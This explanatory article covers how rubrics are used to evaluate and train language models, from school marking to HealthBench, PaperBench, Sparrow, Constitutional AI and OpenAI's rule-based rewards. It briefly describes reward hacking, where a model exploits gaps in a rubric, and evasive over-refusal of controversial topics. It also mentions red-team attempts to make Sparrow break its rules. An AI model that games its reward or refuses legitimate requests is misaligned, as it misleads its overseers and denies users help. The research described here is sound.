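# Rubrics for AI systems: evaluation, training rewards and emergent criteria

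## What a rubric is and the three ways AI developers use one

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and presentations, and AI developers now use them to judge how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to users' prompts. Some responses are easy to check because they are either right or wrong, such as answers to arithmetic problems. Others have several qualities that vary separately. Medical advice can be accurate but hard to follow, or clear but missing an important warning, and a single mark out of ten does not show which. A rubric splits the judgement into parts that people can inspect and dispute one at a time.

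Educators often reserve the word "rubric" for a tool that also describes weak, middling and strong work under each criterion, and they call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. AI researchers use the word more loosely. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe a rubric as a checklist of what counts as high quality. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, allow descriptions of performance levels but do not require them. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric more strictly, requiring explicit wording, a stated structure, independent criteria, and checks that different evaluators can repeat. Rubrics in use often don't meet all these requirements. Independence is especially hard to achieve, since a criterion about the correct dose of a medicine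 means little if the response recommends no medicine.

### Criteria, weights and judges

A criterion is one item of a rubric, and its weight is the number of points it carries. The judge, which some papers call a "verifier" or "grader", is the person or language model that decides whether a response meets the criterion. The aggregation is the rule that turns the verdicts into one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write a rubric as a list of pairs, each consisting of a weight *w* and a function *c* that returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. In their basic version, the score is the sum of *w* × *c* over all criteria, divided by the sum of the weights. Their rubrics have between 7 and 20 items, and without the division a long rubric would yield higher scores than a short one.

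Chen and colleagues distinguish three forms of judging by how fine-grained they are. A holistic judgement is one overall score or preference. An analytic rubric has several dimensions, and the judge scores each on a scale. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes one used at the investment firm Vanguard to assess rewritten search queries. The judge gives each query 0, 1 or 2 on four qualities: keeping the user's intent, keeping names and dates, being specific and being well formed. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues regard the holistic form as a precursor to rubrics because it has no parts to inspect. All three forms can apply to a finished response or to the steps that led to it. Judging the steps is useful when a model reaches a correct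 answer through faulty reasoning.

Developers usually have a language model do the judging because there are too many responses for people to read. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each training prompt, from sets of about 20,000 prompts, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score them. A language model may lack some of the rubric writer's expert knowledge, so Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to be self-contained, with all the information needed to apply it. For example, "States that 38 °C or above counts as a fever" is self-contained, but "Gives the correct temperature threshold for fever" is not, because it leaves out the threshold.

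A rubric may also cover every prompt or only one. Shan and Shao use "constitution" for principles that hold whatever the user asks, and "rubric", in a narrower sense, for criteria fitted to a particular prompt. For example, a constitution could include "Avoid causing harm", while a rubric for a question about a sick child could include "Does not recommend aspirin". Shan and Shao connect the two with notation from Bayesian statistics, in which a constitution is a probability distribution P(*R*) over possible criteria and a rubric comes from P(*R* | *x*), the distribution given the prompt *x*. They use the notation mainly to sort methods, and say that many of the systems they sort do no exact Bayesian updating.

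### A worked example

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about fever in a six-week-old baby. A doctor might write four criteria for grading the response. Three add points, and the fourth subtracts points for a dangerous error. The chatbot tells the parent to take the baby to hospital at once and lists other warning signs, such as poor feeding. It doesn't say what temperature counts as a fever, and it recommends aspirin, which is unsafe for infants.

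| Criterion | Points | Does the response match it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to seek urgent care | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Gives the temperature threshold | +3 | No | 0 |
| Names other warning signs | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The response earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points. The maximum is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, so its score is 3/10, or 0.3.

The example follows the scoring rule of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a response's total is divided by the sum of the positive points available (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). A response therefore gains nothing by leaving aspirin out, but loses four points by recommending it. If it met all three positive criteria and still recommended aspirin, it would score 0.6. A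 doctor who thinks that is too high for an answer recommending aspirin to a baby would have to set a heavier penalty, and the rubric at least makes that disagreement easy to locate.

A response that only recommends aspirin scores −0.4, and descriptions of HealthBench differ on how to treat negative scores. The scoring code that Ravichandran and colleagues print raises any negative score to zero, so a harmful answer counts as no worse than an empty one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol, allows individual scores to be negative and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. If one response scores 0.8 and another scores −0.4, their average is 0.2 under the official protocol and 0.4 under the printed code.

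The score also depends on whether warnings are phrased positively or negatively. Gunjal and colleagues phrase theirs positively, so a response gains points for avoiding an error. In the fever rubric, the last criterion would become "does not recommend aspirin", worth +4, and the maximum would rise to 14. The same response would then earn 7 of 14 points, or 0.5, although the judge's four verdicts have not changed. An irrelevant reply about the weather would earn 4 of 14 because it does not mention aspirin. Scores from two rubrics are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same convention, even when their criteria assess the same things.

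### Rewards and the limits of automatic checks

Developers can also use a score of this kind to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) produces responses, some procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. Rewards can come from human preferences. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and give new responses a number, without reasons. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models also tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need large volumes of comparisons. A verifiable reward avoids both problems by using an exact check, such as comparing the solution of a mathematics problem with the known answer or running tests on a piece of software. But this requires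 a known answer or a test, and most of what people ask has neither. Motwani and colleagues, citing 2025 research by Chatterji and colleagues, report that 56.4% of real use is open-ended, including creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations. Specialist work has the same difficulty. According to Bansal and colleagues, only an expert can judge whether a rewritten search query suits a financial firm's documents, because that depends on regulation and in-house terminology, and the expert's answer is a matter of degree.

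Verifiable rewards are also usually sparse, meaning that a response either passes or fails. Bansal and colleagues use a training method in which the policy learns from differences in reward within a group of responses to the same prompt. They calculate that if the policy succeeds once in ten tries and the group has eight responses, all eight will fail about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). Every response in those groups scores zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A dense reward gives partial credit, so a near miss scores higher than a complete failure. In their experiment, a pass-or-fail reward differed between responses in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% for a dense reward. However, the dense reward combined a rubric score with an automatic measure of search results, so the increase cannot be attributed to the rubric alone.

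Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion ("matches the known answer") and a weight of 1. Rubrics extend automatic checking to tasks with several requirements, but a fallible judge replaces the exact check.

### Three uses

Chen and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in May 2026, distinguish three uses of rubrics. The first is evaluation, where a developer scores a model's responses to find where they fall short. Over many questions about sick children, scores on the fever criteria might show that a model reliably advises taking babies to hospital but seldom states the threshold. The second use is as a dense training signal. The same verdicts become a reward, and a response that omits only the threshold gets a higher reward than one that also omits the hospital advice. In the third use, which they call "agentic-intrinsic",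 the model generates criteria itself and revises them as its responses change, so nobody outside the training process has to supply them.

These are different ways of using a rubric, so a reader can't tell from the wording of the four fever criteria whether they belong to a test or to a reward. Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench for both. They set aside 1,000 of its prompts for testing and trained models on about 3,500 others. In one version, the reward was based on the physicians' own rubrics, so the rubrics for training and testing came from the same benchmark.

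The same rubric can be good enough for one use and too weak for another. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks, although one adds a correct but needless remark about solubility in acid. This makes an evaluation slightly less precise. If the same score is used as a training reward, nothing in it discourages the padding, and the model may learn to exploit such gaps. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it should measure does not.

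Dividing rubrics into these three uses is helpful, but the categories overlap. Evaluation and training differ in what the score is for. Self-generated criteria differ from both in who writes them, and they usually serve to produce a training reward. Chen and colleagues also arrange the uses as historical stages, with explicit evaluation criteria up to 2023, rubrics as scalable rewards in 2025 and 2026, and self-generated criteria from 2026 on. These boundaries are rough, since the evaluation stage includes Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that used written principles to train a model.

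### Three meanings of "emergent"

Criteria are emergent if people or models find or revise them by looking at outputs, instead of setting them beforehand. Three processes fit that description, and they differ in who or what decides whether a new criterion is good.

A person may discover criteria while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professional developers grade a model's output on a task that involved extracting names from social media posts. Two developers started with the rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, both wanted to require this of only most items. Others wanted to add criteria when they saw types of error they had not foreseen. People need criteria to grade, but they find out what their criteria are by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.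 In the fever case, a doctor might think of a criterion against delay only after reading a response that advises waiting until morning. Five of the nine developers showed criteria drift, but a study of nine people on one task cannot show how common it is. Throughout, the grader has the authority to add or reject any new criterion.

Criteria can also come from comparing responses. For *OpenRubrics* (2025), a language model received preference pairs (two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better) and wrote criteria that would explain each choice. Some were "hard rules", which restate explicit demands in the prompt, and others were "principles", which cover broader qualities such as sound reasoning. The researchers kept a rubric only if judging with it reproduced the human preferences. No person has to write or approve each criterion, but human choices still determine which rubrics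 are kept. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* compares candidate responses during training and uses their differences to add new criteria to the reward. Comparing the two limewater answers, for instance, could yield a criterion against irrelevant detail.

Finally, the model in training can write the criteria. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) train one model in two alternating roles. As the policy it answers questions, and as the rubric generator it writes criteria for judging the answers. A separate small model, which stays fixed during training, acts as judge. A rubric earns a high reward if it leads the judge to score the preferred answer of a pair well above the other. No person labels these pairs. In one of the three methods for building them, the preferred answer is the one the policy produced later in training, on the assumption that the policy has improved.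 This assumption replaces the human grades or preferences used elsewhere. If the policy got worse for a while, this method would reward criteria that favour the worse answers.

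## Rubrics for evaluation: from school marking to expert benchmarks

Educators took up rubrics because markers often disagree about the same piece of work. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, recount how Starch and Elliott had 142 teachers mark two English papers on a 100-point scale in 1912. Marks ranged from 60 to 97 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other. Almost a century later, Brimi found a range of 50 to 93 among teachers specially trained to assess writing. Teachers also disagree with their own earlier marks. In 1930, Eells had 61 teachers mark the same history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart. On a typical assignment, only about a quarter of them gave the same mark both times.

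Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, studied why readers grade the same paper differently. They had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students without common criteria. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 0 means their grades were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found a core of agreement and five "schools of thought", groups of readers who valued similar things. One school cared most about ideas, and another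 about grammar and spelling. Later writing rubrics often scored much the same qualities separately, so that no reader could let one quality decide the whole grade.

Schools could also deal with disagreement by averaging several readers' marks. Psychologists estimate the reliability of such an average with the Spearman–Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of readers and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. With *r* at 0.31, it takes nine readers to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard. Few schools can pay nine people to read every essay. A rubric is cheaper if it raises *r* by getting readers to look for the same things.

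Reliability is how consistently the same work gets the same mark, whether from different people or from one person on two occasions. Validity is how well the marks measure what they are supposed to measure. A rubric can make marks more reliable without making them more valid. For example, counting spelling mistakes is a very reliable way to mark an essay but a poor way to find out whether its argument is sound.

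Jonsson and Svingby came to roughly that view in a 2007 review of 75 studies of rubrics. They concluded, as quoted in *What Is a Rubric?*, that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by sample work or training for the markers. But Jönsson and Balan note that most of the assessments in the review fell short of acceptable reliability. Jonsson and Svingby also found that a rubric does not make judgements valid by itself, so somebody has to check the rubric too. A 2014 review by Brookhart and Chen was more favourable about reliability, provided that the criteria are clear and the markers are adequately trained.

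Jönsson and Balan also tested whether splitting up a judgement affects how much graders agree. They randomly divided 24 teachers into two groups and had both grade the English writing of the same four 12-year-olds, each of whom had done four assignments. Thirteen teachers graded each assignment during the semester and then set an overall grade. The other eleven received all the assignments at once and set only an overall grade. Agreement on overall grades was 66% in the first group and 46% in the second. The sample was small. Because the teachers split the work by assignment rather than by criterion, the result is better evidence for breaking judgements into parts than for rubrics in particular.

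### Language models as markers

By 2023, chatbots were giving long, open-ended answers, and hiring people to assess them was slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to mark answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. It either gave an answer a mark out of ten or chose the better of two answers, as human markers do in comparative judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the result that made such judges popular: they agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But Zheng and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. Chen and colleagues class MT-Bench as holistic.

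G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues published in the same year, was closer to a school rubric. A person defines one quality, such as the coherence of a summary. GPT-4 turns the definition into evaluation steps, follows them, and gives a score from 1 to 5. Language models often return the same whole number for many different texts, so G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by how likely the model is to give it. If the model gives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. On news summaries, G-Eval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, which was better than earlier automatic measures but still a loose match.

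A judge that matches the average reader may not match any individual reader, as the five schools of thought from 1961 suggest. Hashemi and colleagues (2024) designed *LLM-Rubric* to predict individual raters. They wrote nine questions about conversations between people and an information-seeking assistant, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations. For each question, a language model gives a probability to every possible answer. These predictions often agreed poorly with human ratings, so they trained a small neural network to convert them into the ratings a particular person would give, which is called calibration. The network has some parameters shared by all raters and others specific to each rater, so it can learn, for example, that one person cares little about citations. It predicted overall satisfaction on a four-point scale with a typical error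 of less than half a point, about half the error without calibration. It also replaces hand-set weights with learned ones. However, it needs past ratings from each person, which makes it more practical for a company with regular raters than for a public benchmark.

Cook and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach with TICK, in which a language model turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. If a user wants a 200-word product description in French, the checklist might include "Is the text in French?" and "Is it about 200 words long?" A model that judged with these checklists agreed exactly with human preferences 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.4% when it scored responses directly. When human raters used the checklists, agreement between them rose from 0.194 to 0.256, which is still low on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Chen and colleagues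 place TICK among rubrics that take their criteria from the explicit demands of a task. Such checklists can easily miss what users expect without asking for it, such as a warning about a dangerous step in a recipe.

### PaperBench: a tree of sub-tasks

A short checklist suits a single answer, but some work takes an expert days and has hundreds of parts. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI wrote rubrics for work of this kind. They asked AI agents (language models that can run code and use other tools) to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agents had to work from scratch, without looking at the authors' code or the rubric. After each attempt, the researchers ran the agent's code on a fresh machine so that it could not get credit for numbers it had typed in.

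Each rubric is a tree whose root is the general requirement that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. Below it are the individual contributions, which branch into increasingly narrow requirements. The writers divided these until an expert who knew the paper could check each item in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 of these final items, called leaves. There are three types of leaf, and the judge marks each leaf 1 or 0. For Code Development leaves, the judge checks whether the agent has written the right code; for Execution leaves, whether the code has run; and for Result Match leaves, whether the results agree with the paper's.

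Scores then pass up the tree. Each item is weighted relative to the other items under the same parent, and the parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Suppose a paper's main method has a weight of 3 and a side experiment has a weight of 1, and an agent gets everything right except the main result.

| Contribution | Leaf | Weight among siblings | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method (weight 3) | Correct code | 1 | Yes |
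| Main method (weight 3) | Code has run | 1 | Yes |
| Main method (weight 3) | Results match | 2 | No |
| Side experiment (weight 1) | Correct code | 1 | Yes |
| Side experiment (weight 1) | Results match | 1 | Yes |

The main method scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and the side experiment 2/2 = 1. The whole attempt scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625, although the agent met four of the five leaves. A leaf's share of the total is the product of the shares along its branch, so the missing result accounts for 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375 of the score. If the writers split the side experiment into 50 leaves, it still counts for a quarter of the score, whereas in a flat list of equally weighted items those 50 would make up most of it.

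Starace and colleagues say that the Result Match leaf nodes alone would be enough to define a successful replication. They added the other types to give partial credit, so code that looks right can earn points even if it fails. They also released a cheaper version of the benchmark that checks only the code. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full version with the same setup, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48).

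Marking one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an automatic judge and tested it on attempts at five papers that people had already graded. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of met items that it finds. Random guessing scored 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 at a cost of about $66 per attempt, while o1 scored 0.84 for $830. o3-mini therefore seems the sensible choice, though Starace and colleagues say that it is less accurate than an expert and does not always give the same verdict twice.

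Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, averaging 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and the four other models scored below 10%. When Starace and colleagues stopped the agents from finishing early and prompted them to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%. A PaperBench score therefore depends on the setup as well as the model. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are not a guide to the agents of late 2026. The rubrics are harder to replace than the scores, because each took several weeks to write and approve, with help from one of the paper's authors, and Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train other people to write them well enough.

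### HealthBench: physicians' criteria and a model judge

OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, covers many more tasks, but they are smaller. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a benchmark that tests Chinese medical models, 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

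HealthBench uses the scoring rule from the fever example, which deducts points for dangerous errors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two typical criteria: a response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. In the 3,474 conversations that Agnoli and colleagues scored, about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. Physicians therefore put a good deal of effort into predicting errors, but a response loses no points for an error that nobody predicted unless a general criterion covers it.

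The choice of criteria and points is also open to criticism. *GAPS*, a 2025 proposal for a rival benchmark, objects that the physicians who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria gave no reason for ranking one above another, and that the criteria aren't tied to medical guidelines. *GAPS* generates criteria from published guidelines, which makes each criterion easier to trace, though guidelines may include little on how to explain a risk to a frightened parent.

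GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges whether a response matches each criterion. Arora and colleagues checked its judgements against physicians'. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Most cases had two judgements, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. Arora and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". That judge would score about 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", or 0.44 overall. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the judgements, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

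So GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other. That is a good result by the standards of marking research, but it has two limits. The check covered only the 34 "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations, not the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. And two judges can pass the check and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) ran the same test on Google's Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, again higher than the physicians, who scored 0.672 by this calculation. Yet when Gemma and GPT-4.1 judged the same OpenAI model, Gemma gave it a score 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria for single conversations, so no fixed correction would make the two judges' scores match. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has scored them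 all.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why the physicians disagreed. Differences in how lenient the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular cases, including how a particular physician reacted to a particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on the borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark writers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing details, but probably not by much, since missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation.

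The comparison with 1961 is encouraging in that a physician answering one narrow question has less room for personal taste than a reader grading a whole essay, and leniency mattered little on HealthBench. But physicians still disagreed in nearly a quarter of cases, even though other physicians had agreed on the criteria beforehand. These figures all measure reliability, and separate tests of validity are needed to show whether responses with higher HealthBench scores are better for patients.

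### Scores and uses in 2026

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. In a chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, GPT-4o scores 32.0%, o1 41.8% and o3 59.8%. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations, o3 scores 31.6% and GPT-4o zero. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians have validated, all seven models in the chart score between 82% and 93%. That version was close to saturation, the point at which nearly all responses meet a criterion, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Because developers also train models on HealthBench's rubrics, a high score has become harder to interpret.

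OpenAI has also released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work, again with a physician-written rubric for each case. Because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, the benchmark deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. An answer of 4,000 characters therefore loses about six points out of 100.

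Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a public leaderboard, lists systems' scores as of May 2026. A system called MDIA led with 62.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product built on it, scored 59. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7. The models' answers met physicians' written criteria more fully than physicians' own answers did, but this does not show that GPT-5.4 is a better doctor. The rubrics give points for what a written answer contains, and a model can list every caveat in seconds, while a physician writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows.

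Who made the benchmark can matter too. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports on a 2026 study by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They compared two specialist medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the general models did better. But EMARKETER notes that one of the tests was HealthBench, which OpenAI created. If an OpenAI model also judges the answers, the same company has supplied the questions, the judge and one of the models tested. That doesn't prove the result wrong, but a second judge from another company would make it more convincing.

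Researchers also use rubrics to audit products already in use. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and scored the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Because each criterion belongs to a category, the audit could also show that they scored 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. The summaries averaged 283 words, so omissions are unsurprising. More worryingly, on questions for which physicians had predicted a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

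The specialist benchmarks of 2026 extend the method to other fields and kinds of work. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which covers everyday stress and relationships as well as the emergencies that most earlier tests concentrated on. PhysicianBench tests agents that work with electronic health records. According to *InclusionMed*, it has 100 cases and 670 checkpoints. Some checkpoints are exact software checks, such as whether the agent changed the right entry in the record, and others are rubric criteria for reasoning and documentation. An agent must pass both kinds to succeed at a case.

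Under this all-or-nothing rule, strengths cannot make up for a serious failure, as they could in the fever example. *ClinConsensus* uses a milder version. Each of its cases has 30 criteria, and a response gets no credit unless it meets a minimum number, which physicians helped to set. Both rules make it harder for a poor response to look acceptable, but they also throw away information about how poor it was, which is useful to a developer trying to improve a weak model.

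Companies that build their own agents face the same choice when deciding whether a new version is ready for customers. In November 2026, Microsoft added several kinds of rubric to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Developers can rate qualities from 1 to 5 and weight them, or use a pass-or-fail checklist in which the agent must meet every item that applies. Microsoft recommends the checklist for non-negotiable requirements. For a restaurant's booking agent, these might include confirming the date and refusing parties of more than eight. Safety rubrics give two verdicts, one on whether the agent did something forbidden, such as revealing another customer's details, and one on whether it refused a legitimate request. If these were combined into a single average, an agent could make up for leaks by being helpful, or look safe by refusing everything.

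Each of Microsoft's task-level rubrics applies to a single case. For example, a reviewer might read the transcript of a real conversation and notice that the agent explained a refund without mentioning the 30-day deadline. The reviewer's note becomes a criterion for that conversation, and the developer can rerun the case on the agent's next version to check whether it mentions the deadline.

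## Written rules as rewards in safety training, from 2022

In 2022, DeepMind and Anthropic each built written rules into training, which can correct the faults that evaluation only reveals. Both began with safety, where developers can state much of what they want as things a chatbot should not do. Training on human preferences alone had worked poorly for this. Anthropic's researchers found that people comparing responses had rewarded evasive ones, so their assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. And no one could read tens of thousands of these choices and work out what standard they implied.

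### Sparrow and Constitutional AI

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions with the help of web searches. The researchers divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". A participant received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a rule model, which estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken a given rule in a conversation. A second model predicted which responses people would prefer.

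During reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the scores for all the rules, then put this average and the preference score on a common scale and added them. With 23 rules, a response that is certain to break one and follow the rest has an average only about 4% below the maximum. When Sparrow picked the best of several finished answers, the researchers used a geometric mean instead (the 23rd root of the product of the 23 scores). If a response is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the last, its geometric mean is about 18% below the maximum.

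People trying to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues also tested whether separate rules worked better than one general rule against harm. Raters who judged the same conversations both ways agreed more on whether any specific rule had been broken (0.53, corrected for chance) than on whether the general one had (0.37). A model trained on rule-by-rule verdicts also detected breaches better than one trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label, ranking a conversation with a breach above one without 85% of the time, compared with 77%.

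Separate rules also left gaps. When participants tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harm that no specific rule covered. A judge that reads one conversation at a time also cannot detect a pattern across many. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet reinforcement learning raised its average bias on ambiguous questions about social groups from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype.

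Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a language model instead of people to judge harm. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to written principles, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a language model received a prompt, two responses and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and chose the better response. One principle favours what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward.

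Sparrow's rule model gives a separate probability for each rule, so a developer can see which one a response probably broke. Constitutional AI also has a list of principles, but it does not score a response on each one. Each comparison produces a single verdict on which of two whole responses is better, and the preference model combines all the verdicts into one score. Many of the 16 principles were variations on "less harmful". Drawing them at random made the preference model more robust, but did not make it measure 16 separate qualities.

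Even so, crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, and it was almost never evasive. With too much training, however, it became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues had no separate score for tone that they could give more weight, but they rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The responses seemed to improve, though the researchers did not measure this.

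### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, combined separate rules, as in Sparrow, with a language model as judge, as in Constitutional AI. They objected that an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Human labellers can also have too much discretion. When OpenAI asked people to rank responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

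The method starts from guidelines that sort requests into categories and set the ideal behaviour for each. A request for help with a crime calls for a "hard refusal", which contains only a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A request about methods of self-harm calls for a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the user's feelings, gently encourages them to seek help, and declines to describe methods. The model should comply with all other requests, even if the wording looks alarming, as in a question about stealing a base in baseball.

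Mu and colleagues then broke these ideals into 21 propositions, which are narrow true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" and "contains disallowed content". The type of request determines whether a proposition counts for or against a response. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal and undesirable in a hard one.

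A language model judges each proposition separately by answering yes or no. As in G-Eval, the researchers use the probabilities behind the answers, so a doubtful case might score 0.6. They tested this judge on 518 responses that they had labelled by hand. Because safety judges are sensitive to wording, they had to revise the instructions for each proposition until the judge's verdicts were accurate. The largest model they tried was right 94% of the time on average, while the smallest was right 44% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

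They also grouped the propositions into five classes, ranging from "ideal" to "disallowed". To get the probability of a class, they multiplied the probabilities of its propositions and rescaled the results so that the five classes summed to 1. A hard refusal therefore has 20 features: 15 propositions and five classes. The total reward is

*R*(total) = *R*(reward model) + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

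where each *φ* is the value of a feature and each *w* is its weight. The reward model is an ordinary one, trained on human judgements of helpfulness alone. It may therefore score working malware above a refusal, and the weights have to be large enough to reverse that order.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to examples instead of choosing them by hand. For each training prompt, they had a model write four responses whose correct order followed from the guidelines. For a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones, and one that gave the user the forbidden content. For every pair in which one response should rank higher, the fitting procedure computes a hinge loss:

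max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better))

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one, and the procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

### A refusal scored with three propositions

Suppose a user asks for code that steals passwords, and the rule-based reward has only three features, weighted +2 for "refuses", −2 for "judgmental" and −3 for "contains disallowed content". The numbers in this example are invented.

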